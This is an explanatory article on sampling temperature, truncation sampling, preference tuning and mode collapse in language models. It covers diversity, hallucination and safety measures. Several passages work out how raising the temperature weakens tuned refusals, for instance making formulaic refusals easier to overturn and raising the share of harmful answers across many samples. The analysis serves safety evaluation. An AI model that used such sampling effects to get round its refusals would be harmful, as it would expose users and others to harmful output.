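# Sampling temperature, output diversity and safety in preference-tuned language models

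## Background: temperature, preference tuning and what each does to a model's answers

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random this choice is. The program nearly always picks the most likely token at low temperatures but often picks others at high temperatures. At high temperatures, the same prompt therefore yields different answers on different tries.

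Preference tuning changes the model itself, pushing a raw text predictor towards answers that people, or a second model standing in for people, rate highly. Tuned models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, but they also tend to give much the same answer every time. A user who wants more variety, for fiction or brainstorming, can raise the temperature, but this adds randomness to everything the model writes, including refusals and facts. Studies partly disagree about how far the temperature can rise before answers turn incoherent, false or harmful, and whether that limit depends on the use. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they score one answer per prompt or count any failure among many answers.

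### From scores to probabilities

The model's last step produces a score z_i, called a logit, for each token i. Dividing the scores by the temperature T and applying the softmax function gives the probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Dividing the scores by a positive number never reorders them, so the most likely token stays the most likely at every temperature and only its lead changes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the limits. As T approaches 0, all the probability gathers on the top token, and always taking that token is called greedy decoding. As T grows without bound, every token becomes equally likely. Between these limits, the entropy of the choice, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises steadily with T. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula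 gives the probability that a system is in each of its energy states.

More randomness is useful only up to a point, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the top token has a score of 0, nine good alternatives have scores of −4 each, and about 100,000 unsuitable tokens have scores of −20 each.

| Temperature | Top token | Nine good alternatives | 100,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | practically 0 |
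| 1 | 86% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 2 | 15% | 18% | 67% |

As the temperature rises to about T = 1.5, most of the probability that the top token loses goes to the good alternatives. Above that temperature, the good alternatives' share falls because the probabilities of the 100,000 unsuitable tokens add up, even though each one is still very unlikely at T = 2.

Answers are also long, and one unsuitable token can spoil the rest. If every position had the same probabilities as this one, a run of fifty tokens would contain no unsuitable tokens 99% of the time at T = 1, but less than 1% of the time at T = 1.5. The risk is lower in real text because the model is nearly certain of the next token at many positions, such as the second half of a word.

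The formula applies to one token at a time, so raising T can make a whole answer less varied even though it makes each token more varied given the text before it. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a toy model that writes two tokens. The slightly likelier first token leads to a near coin-flip for the second, while the other makes the second almost certain. Raising T shifts probability towards the less likely first token, so over some range the two-token answer becomes less varied. With their numbers, the answer's entropy falls by only about 2% between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5, and they leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

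### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens before one is sampled and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

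In the example at T = 2, with truncation after the temperature step, top-k with k = 10 removes all the unsuitable tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 does the same, and the good alternatives end up with 55% of the remaining probability. Top-p with p = 0.9 does badly because the ten sensible tokens hold only 33% of the probability, so reaching 90% means including some 85,000 unsuitable ones. Software also differs in whether it truncates before or after applying the temperature, so "T = 2" does not fully describe a setting.

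Howard, Su and colleagues (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026) credit truncation methods that adapt to the distribution, such as min-p, with making high temperatures practical. How well these methods do so has to be tested. If they work, the safety question becomes more pressing, because a user gains little from a weakened refusal when the text that replaces it is incoherent.

### From text predictor to assistant

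Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if the text were a questionnaire. Developers usually then train the model on example prompts with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the classic form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answer the labellers would prefer, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. The labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The tuning used less than 2% of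 the compute and data used for pretraining.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally penalize the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model that preference tuning starts from. The parameter β sets the strength of this penalty, and a small β lets the preferences change the model more. An exact formula gives the ideal balance of reward and penalty.

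Refusals come largely from the same process. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers produced separate sets of preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked the model for help with ordinary text tasks for the first set, and tried to provoke it into using toxic language or helping with harmful acts such as bank robbery for the second.

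Nothing in this procedure rewards variety. The reward model scores each answer separately, so a model that tells every user the same good joke gets no lower score for repeating it. Developers often want this sameness in refusals and factual answers.

### How researchers measure variety, falsehood and harm

The simplest measures of output diversity compare wording. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses two common ones, Distinct-n and Self-BLEU. Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences that are distinct. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more varied answers. Measures of meaning turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and compute the distances between vectors. The Vendi score, one of several measures in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), converts the similarities between answers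 into an effective number of distinct answers. Another measure in the same paper uses a classifier trained on human annotations to count functionally different answers.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint after each training stage. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the tuned reasoning model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told similar stories with a richer vocabulary. Random tokens sampled at high temperature also raise Distinct-n, so a diversity score means little without some check on quality. Variety is also not always desirable, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues for choosing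 the measure to suit the task.

Hallucination is harder to define. *HalluScan* (2026) has a judge model split an answer into claims and reports the share that are unsupported. *PhantomBench* (2026) counts every answer in which the model does not abstain as a hallucination, which makes sense only for questions with no right answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asks about entities that do not exist and records how often models invent details. That rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% for GLM-4.6 as the supplied context grew longer, so a study of temperature has to hold context length and other factors constant.

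Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want "I don't know" counted separately. They also divide confident errors by whether any rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting brings out the right answer. If one does, the model had usable knowledge but misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. A higher temperature might turn an admission of ignorance into a false statement, and a score that counts both as errors would show no change. A lower temperature is unlikely to supply a fact that the model cannot produce under any wording.

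Howard and colleagues take the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and measure the share of sampled answers that are still coherent refusals. They call this greedy-refusal preservation. It measures consistency more than safety, because models also refuse some harmless prompts, and answering those does no damage. Two other measures assess safety by judging the answers themselves. The single-sample harmful rate is the chance that one sampled answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, averaged over prompts. The any-of-K harmful rate is the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of K sampled answers is harmful.

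Researchers mostly use other language models to label answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Howard and colleagues take the majority vote of three models. The older method, searching for set phrases, does poorly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The judge model in that study did far better. On 185 answers, its agreement with a human annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.86 for unsafe compliance and 0.91 for refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement.

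Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found six judge models fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that judge models distinguish refusals from unsafe answers well but overrate the harm in empty answers, such as one that promises a step-by-step guide and gives no steps. This second flaw matters more for work on temperature, because high temperatures plausibly produce more empty answers. If they do, a measured rise in harm would be partly an artefact.

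### The first reports of lost diversity

The loss of diversity became widely discussed in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. "Mode collapse" is an older term for when a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with an earlier model, davinci. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token.

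janus also tried the obvious remedy. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text broke down into word salad before it had strayed from the stock reply. The three-group example can reproduce this. Move the nine good alternatives from −4 down to −12, as if tuning had pushed them away from the favourite, and at T = 1.5 they hold 0.3% of the probability against 14% for the unsuitable tokens. The noise arrives first.

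The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* wrongly named RLHF as the cause. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Janus and many others had overlooked a footnote to OpenAI's announcement that mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, that method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model samples, and OpenAI did use RLHF to train the successor, text-davinci-003. Preference tuning may still have contributed to mode collapse in text-davinci-002, because the rated samples came from earlier models and it was unclear how OpenAI had trained those.

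A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran janus's prompts on text-davinci-003. The fixation on 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The essayist gwern objected in the comments that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI researchers had once tuned a model too hard for positive sentiment, and all its stories ended at a wedding party. Such a model can have many plausible options for each word and still end every story the same way. The Olmo 3 story results support gwern's objection, since the stories varied in wording but were similar in content.

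Earlier evidence was anecdotal, but later work measured diversity at each stage of training, first in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and more recently in the Olmo 3 study. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another 4% during direct preference optimization (DPO). The ordinary chat version lost 38% during SFT, a further 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without SFT or DPO, kept 93%. SFT on narrow data can therefore cause most of the loss before preference training begins, and models described as "preference-tuned" have often lost diversity at several stages.

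In an undated commentary, *Generative AI mode collapse*, gwern goes further and calls temperature useless on such models because changing it hardly alters the distribution. Karouzos and colleagues likewise conclude that sampling adjustments alone cannot solve the problem. However, they sampled every model at T = 0.6 in their main comparison, so it does not show how much diversity a higher temperature would restore.

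## What theory predicts when a tuned model is sampled at a higher temperature

An exact formula gives the distribution of answers that preference tuning is meant to produce. Raising the temperature changes that formula in a simple way, so we can check some of gwern's doubts about temperature with arithmetic before looking at experiments.

### The distribution that tuning aims for

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives the answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Tuning looks for the π that maximizes

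average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the tuned model often gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) stresses that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

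With the penalty, the optimum takes a few lines to derive, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Both terms are averages over the tuned model's answers, so they combine into one:

−β · average log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression under π(y) becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by Z, its sum over all possible answers:

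π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. DPO has the same optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that an answer is good, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

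Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148, and a lead of 1 by about 22,000. Second, two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, so a good answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare.

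### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Developers usually fit the reward model on an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model: the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the formula for the optimum. If a share p of raters prefers y, then

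π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and the reference model finds both equally likely. The raters' odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 the tuned model's odds are 4^10, or about a million to 1, so the answer preferred by 20% of raters almost disappears. Slocum and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01 the odds would be 4^100, or more than 10^60 to 1.

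Tuning distorts close splits less. At β = 0.1, a 55/45 split becomes 88/12, and an exact tie stays a tie. At β = 0.01, the same 55/45 split becomes about 500 million to one. These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so a value of β means little without knowing how the developers scaled the reward.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the pursuit of average reward and describes the penalty as opposing that pursuit. The formula supports the second explanation on this point, since a larger β always makes the odds less extreme. A narrower criticism by Slocum and colleagues still holds. The penalty combines a reward for variety with a reward for answers that are likely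 under the reference model, and β sets the strength of both, so a developer who wants more variety must also tie the model more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues' alternative training method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two parts separately.

Exaggerating majorities also has a use. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If the 20% in the example made a mistake, the tuned model should not reproduce it. Similarly, when 80% of raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, few developers would want the model to give the harmful answer 20% of the time.

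### What a higher temperature does to the odds

The simplest case to analyse is sequence-level temperature, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. This also raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. The table shows the effect on the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, and on an unwanted answer that the tuned model gives about once in 10,000 tries at T = 1.

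| Sequence-level temperature | Majority answer over minority answer | Wanted answer over unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.1 trillion to 1 | 100 million to 1 |
| 1 | about 1 million to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1.5 | about 10,300 to 1 | 464 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 256 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

The model's odds match the raters' odds of 4 to 1 only at T = 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1 and 100 when β = 0.01. A moderate rise in temperature therefore increases the minority answer's probability very little.

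A higher temperature adds much more probability to the unwanted answer than to the minority view. At T = 2 the rule is a square root, so 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 100. Tuning makes such answers rare without removing them, because a softmax model generally gives every possible answer some probability, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes. Temperature acts only on the probabilities, whether the answer is a neglected opinion or a harmful instruction. In this example the unwanted answer starts out a hundred times likelier than the minority view and remains likelier at every temperature.

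The square-root rule applies to single answers, but a safety test counts all refusals and all harmful answers. The rule also holds for these groups if they have the same number of wordings and the wordings within each group are equally likely. Otherwise, the group with more wordings has an advantage. In an extreme case, a model has one stock refusal and spreads its 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer evenly over a million wordings. Each harmful wording has a probability of 1 in 10 billion at T = 1. Taking square roots gives each one a weight of 1 in 100,000, so together they outweigh the refusal by 10 to 1 at T = 2. By this arithmetic, raising the temperature more easily undermines refusals in a model that always uses the same words than in one that refuses in many ways. Nonsense also becomes more likely, since there are far more nonsensical strings than sensible ones.

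### Why heating does not bring back the earlier model

It is tempting to think of tuning as cooling, which heating would reverse. Applying a temperature T to the optimum gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y) / (βT))

Sampling at temperature T changes the reward term in the same way as training with a larger penalty, βT instead of β. But a larger penalty would have left π_ref(y) intact, whereas a higher temperature flattens it too. Since π_ref(y) reflects what the reference model learned about grammar, facts and relevance, raising the temperature weakens the influence of that knowledge along with that of the raters' preferences.

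No single temperature restores the reference model's odds for every pair of answers. The 80/20 pair had even odds in the reference model, but at T = 2 its odds are still 1,024 to 1. In another pair, both answers have the same reward and the reference model's odds are 9 to 1. Tuning leaves those odds unchanged, but sampling at T = 2 lowers them to 3 to 1, already more even than in the reference model.

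As an exception, raising the temperature would exactly reverse the tuning if the reward rose linearly with the logarithm of the reference model's probability, because the tuning would then only have sharpened the reference model's distribution. Something close to this may happen in reasoning tasks. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened the distribution of untuned models over whole answers, without training them. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and did better on a coding test. Refusals are less likely to fit this pattern. Developers train them with separate data because earlier models do not reliably refuse, so the reward works against the model's existing tendencies.

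Even if a higher temperature perfectly reversed preference tuning, it would only recover the reference model, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. In the Olmo 3 reasoning model, most of the loss of semantic diversity had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

### Heating whole answers and heating tokens

An ordinary language model applies temperature to one token at a time. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call this "myopic" and illustrate it with a model choosing an action, which replies "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with 30% probability each and something irrelevant with the remaining 10%. They discuss lowering the temperature, but the same calculation applies to raising it. The table treats each word as a token and the irrelevant reply as a single one-token answer.

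| Reply | T = 1 | T = 0.5, whole answer | T = 0.5, by token | T = 2, whole answer | T = 2, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tap cabinet | 30% | 32% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| tap door | 30% | 32% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| close door | 30% | 32% | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| irrelevant | 10% | 4% | 2% | 16% | 19% |

Sequence-level temperature keeps the three equally good replies equally likely, but token-level temperature does not, because two of them start with the same word. "Tap" has a 60% probability as the first word and "close" has 30%, so lowering the temperature favours the "tap" replies and raising it favours the "close" reply. If the "tap" replies had started at 31% each and the "close" reply at 28%, sampling each token at T = 2 would have made the "close" reply the most likely of the three.

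*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. Token-level temperature assigns a whole answer the probability

π(y)^(1/T) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)

Dividing by the sum Z_t makes the probabilities at position t add up to 1, and Z_t depends on the preceding text. Sequence-level temperature uses the same divisor for every answer, so it doesn't change how they rank by probability. With token-level heating, Z_t is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain and larger where many continuations are plausible. In the example, it is 1 after "close" and 1.41 after "tap", which accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 24%. Compared with sequence-level heating, token-level heating therefore disadvantages answers with many open choices, which would favour formulaic text, including stock refusals.

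Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Karan and Du describe a model whose most likely two-token answer, "ab", has a probability of 40%, while "ba" and "bb" have 25% each. The more likely first token is "b", at 50%, so greedy decoding starts with "b" and never produces "ab". Similarly, when a model refuses under greedy decoding, each token of the refusal was the most likely next one, but refusal may not have been the most likely outcome.

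The square-root rule does not by itself give the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a refusal depends entirely on the first token, which starts a refusal rather than a harmful answer with odds of 10,000 to 1. At T = 2, those odds fall to 100 to 1. But a coherent harmful answer also requires the model to sample hundreds more tokens at that temperature without picking an unsuitable one. Such answers would therefore be rarer than 1 in 100, unless truncation sampling removed the unsuitable tokens. Responses that begin as refusals but later turn harmful would raise the rate.

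Exact sequence-level sampling is infeasible for real models because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Shih and colleagues train a model to imitate it, while Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite parts of a draft and keep or reject each change according to its probability. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that samplers like Karan and Du's miss their target distribution at realistic computing budgets. Most of this work studies sharpening, where T is below 1, and its results may not hold above T = 1.

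Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature of a single choice spreads out its probabilities by nearly any reasonable measure, not just entropy. Sequence-level temperature applies to a single choice among whole answers, so raising it always makes answers more varied in this sense. Raising the token-level temperature does not guarantee this, as their two-token toy model showed.

Another of their results, long known in statistics, is that of all distributions with a given entropy, the one reached by raising the temperature has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Raising the temperature is therefore a sensible way to add randomness when you don't know which alternatives are good. But it doesn't help find the good ones, and it keeps the output distribution as close as possible to the tuned model's.

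They also point out that raising the temperature can make the overall mix of answers across prompts less balanced, even as the answers to each prompt become more varied. For example, a model might choose between answers A and B on three prompts, giving A 99.99% of the time on one and 25% of the time on each of the other two, so the overall mix is 50/50. At T = 2, those rates become 99% and 37%, and the overall mix shifts to 57/43. A developer who raises the temperature to balance, for instance, the sex of the doctors in a model's stories could make the balance worse.

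### Why more randomness need not mean more coverage

Entropy, like Distinct-n, rises when a model starts producing nonsense. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) instead uses precision and recall, which compare the model with a target distribution, such as the stories that people write for a given prompt. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible under the target, and recall is the share of the target that the model's output covers. A softmax model gives every string some probability, so recall would always be full if it only measured whether the model could produce each text. The paper therefore uses versions that compare how much probability the two distributions give to each text.

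Their main theorem limits both quantities at high temperatures. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, L the length of the text and D the largest gap between any two token scores that the model produces. At temperature T, no token can have a probability above exp(D/T)/V, so no text of L tokens can have a probability above exp(DL/T)/V^L. Multiplying by the number of acceptable texts gives

precision ≤ (acceptable texts / V^L) · exp(DL/T)

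Recall has a similar bound. As T grows, the exponential approaches 1, so the bound approaches the share of strings that are acceptable, which is tiny for any long text.

This bound is loose at ordinary temperatures. In the earlier three-group example, ten of about 100,000 tokens were sensible and the largest gap was 20. For a single sampled token, the bound on the chance of a sensible choice is 100% or more below about T = 2.2, so it rules nothing out. At T = 4 the bound is 1.5%, and the true figure is 0.6%. The theorem explains why sampling must fail at very high temperatures, but it doesn't give the temperature at which failures begin.

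Verine and colleagues analyse a model that matches the target everywhere except at two positions. At one, it gives some good tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives a little probability to bad tokens. Raising the temperature corrects the first fault but worsens the second. Precision keeps falling as the temperature rises, while recall typically rises to a peak, then declines and settles below its value at T = 1. Recall must fall beyond some temperature if the acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary or the model was already accurate.

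How small that part is depends on the task. Verine and colleagues estimated it by counting the tokens that make up the top 90% of a strong model's probability. It came to 0.03% of the vocabulary for competitive programming and 3.9% for stories, so stories leave more room for error. In their tests on both tasks, raising the temperature increased recall little or not at all before reducing it. In a simpler task, a small model wrote multiplication problems after training on data that underrepresented some numbers. As the temperature rose, its recall first increased clearly and then dropped to zero.

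They conclude that developers should train for coverage and then lower the temperature when they need precision. Their training methods give more weight to examples to which the model assigns low probability. One method raised a small Olmo model's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6, while precision stayed near 81. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0, but precision fell from 77 to 60. These methods were also less stable than ordinary training.

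Preference tuning, by contrast, concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards. By this argument, tuned models should gain little from a higher temperature unless their good alternatives kept a fair share of the probability. The argument also suggests treating harmful prompts separately. If every acceptable answer to a prompt is a refusal, covering more of the target only adds more ways to refuse, and any precision lost to the higher temperature is a loss of safety or coherence.

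### Where real models depart from the formula

The analysis so far assumes that training reaches the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and similar algorithms optimize only approximations of the penalized objective. Some developers drop the penalty, and then the formula does not apply.

Real training can destroy more variety than the formula predicts. The clearest analyses concern reinforcement learning on tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong, so all correct answers have the same reward. As β shrinks on these tasks, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative odds of its right answers unchanged. Dymetman shows why a real model may end up elsewhere if the network can't represent that optimum exactly. In one example, a model that keeps nearly the ideal mix of right answers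 but is wrong 7% of the time is compared with one that is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the same right answer in 88% of cases. The more repetitive model scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.06.

The training process can have the same effect without any such limit on the network. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealized version of one algorithm with no KL penalty. In that version, if one correct type of solution starts out even slightly more common than the others, it eventually ends up with all the probability, although they all earn the same reward. Preference tuning uses graded rewards and usually keeps the penalty, so these results suggest a possible risk there but do not show that it occurs.

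Training can also stop well short of the optimum, which leaves more variety than the formula predicts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. In that case the length of training matters more than β, and the model may never reach the million-to-one odds in the 80/20 example.

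The temperature rule applies however a model was trained, but using it requires the model's probabilities at temperature 1, which β does not determine. One model might favour refusal on a prompt by 100 to 1, while another tuned with the same β favours it by a billion to 1. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would take the square root of those odds, reducing them to 10 to 1 and about 32,000 to 1.

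## Diversity experiments: what a higher temperature restores and where the text breaks down

Applying the temperature rule requires a model's probabilities at T = 1, which researchers can measure directly on models whose weights are public. These measurements show how concentrated a tuned model's probabilities are. In other experiments, researchers raise the temperature and record how much variety returns before the text becomes incoherent.

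### How few choices a tuned model has

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure concentration with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For answers of N tokens it is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. If twelve tokens are equally likely at every step, B is 12. If every step is a 95/5 split between two tokens, B is about 1.2.

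H depends on every possible answer, so B is estimated from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For short answers, the estimate averages the entropy at each step. For long ones, it uses the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, whose average approaches the same value as the answer gets longer.

On tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions. At the start of an answer, the drop could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 equally likely openings, and 1.2 to two or three.

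Even 1.2 effective choices per token correspond to some 80 million equally likely texts over a hundred tokens. But gwern's objection to next-token entropy applies here too, since those texts could all be rewordings of the same story rather than different stories.

The training stage that most narrows the choice differs between models. On story prompts, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42% and DPO cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

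The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. This may help explain why text sampled at a high temperature breaks down so abruptly, though they did not test that explanation. An unsuitable token is also unexpected context, so it probably leaves the next choice more open, and a high temperature then makes another bad pick more likely.

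Sampling settings should have little effect on a model with few plausible next tokens. To test this, Yang and colleagues had five models answer science and mathematics questions, first at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 and then at T = 1 without truncation.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
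| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, tuned for reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The reported loss is typically under 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. The tuned 8B Llama is an exception. It lost 20%, slightly more than the untuned 70B model. Size seems to matter about as much as tuning. The test stopped at T = 1, so it doesn't show that tuned models are insensitive to higher temperatures.

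Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor with top-p at 0.9, which discards roughly the least likely tenth of the probability at each step. Much of the variety that a higher temperature adds, good and bad, comes from that tenth, so a low branching factor doesn't show that raising the temperature is pointless.

### Short answers: the T = 2.5 correction

The best result for temperature comes from an early Anthropic paper on calibration, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). When a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a probability of 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time. The paper's base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but models tuned with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated.

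A single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. In a choice between two options, this correction lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. In an earlier evaluation of gender bias, RLHF models had similarly scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. In these cases tuning acted roughly like lowering the temperature, which the formula for the optimum allows only as an exception. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

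The result doesn't apply to writing. Most of their calibration tests used the model's probabilities for a few labelled options, such as "(A)" and "(B)", so they had no long tail of unsuitable tokens. In the earlier three-group example, unsuitable tokens would hold 92% of the probability at T = 2.5, so a program that writes text would sample one at almost every step.

Questions with a few fixed answers often don't require sampling at a high temperature. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) had a language model play a shopper responding to prices. They recorded the probabilities at the token where the model commits to a choice, instead of only the choice, and reached a sufficiently accurate estimate with about a twentieth of the computation.

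### Longer text: more words, few new ideas

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer questions as a member of a demographic group, such as Black women, and put the same questions to members of that group. The questions covered topics such as immigration and what life is like for the group in America. At T = 1, the models' answers were less varied than the people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five positions, a hundred answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

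The researchers then raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, including strings of broken words. It matched human variety only at that temperature, and only in the share of unusual words and word pairs, which nonsense inflates. On the two measures based on embeddings and the count of positions, its answers were still less varied than the human ones. For this model and these questions, no temperature tested gave answers that were both coherent and as varied as people's.

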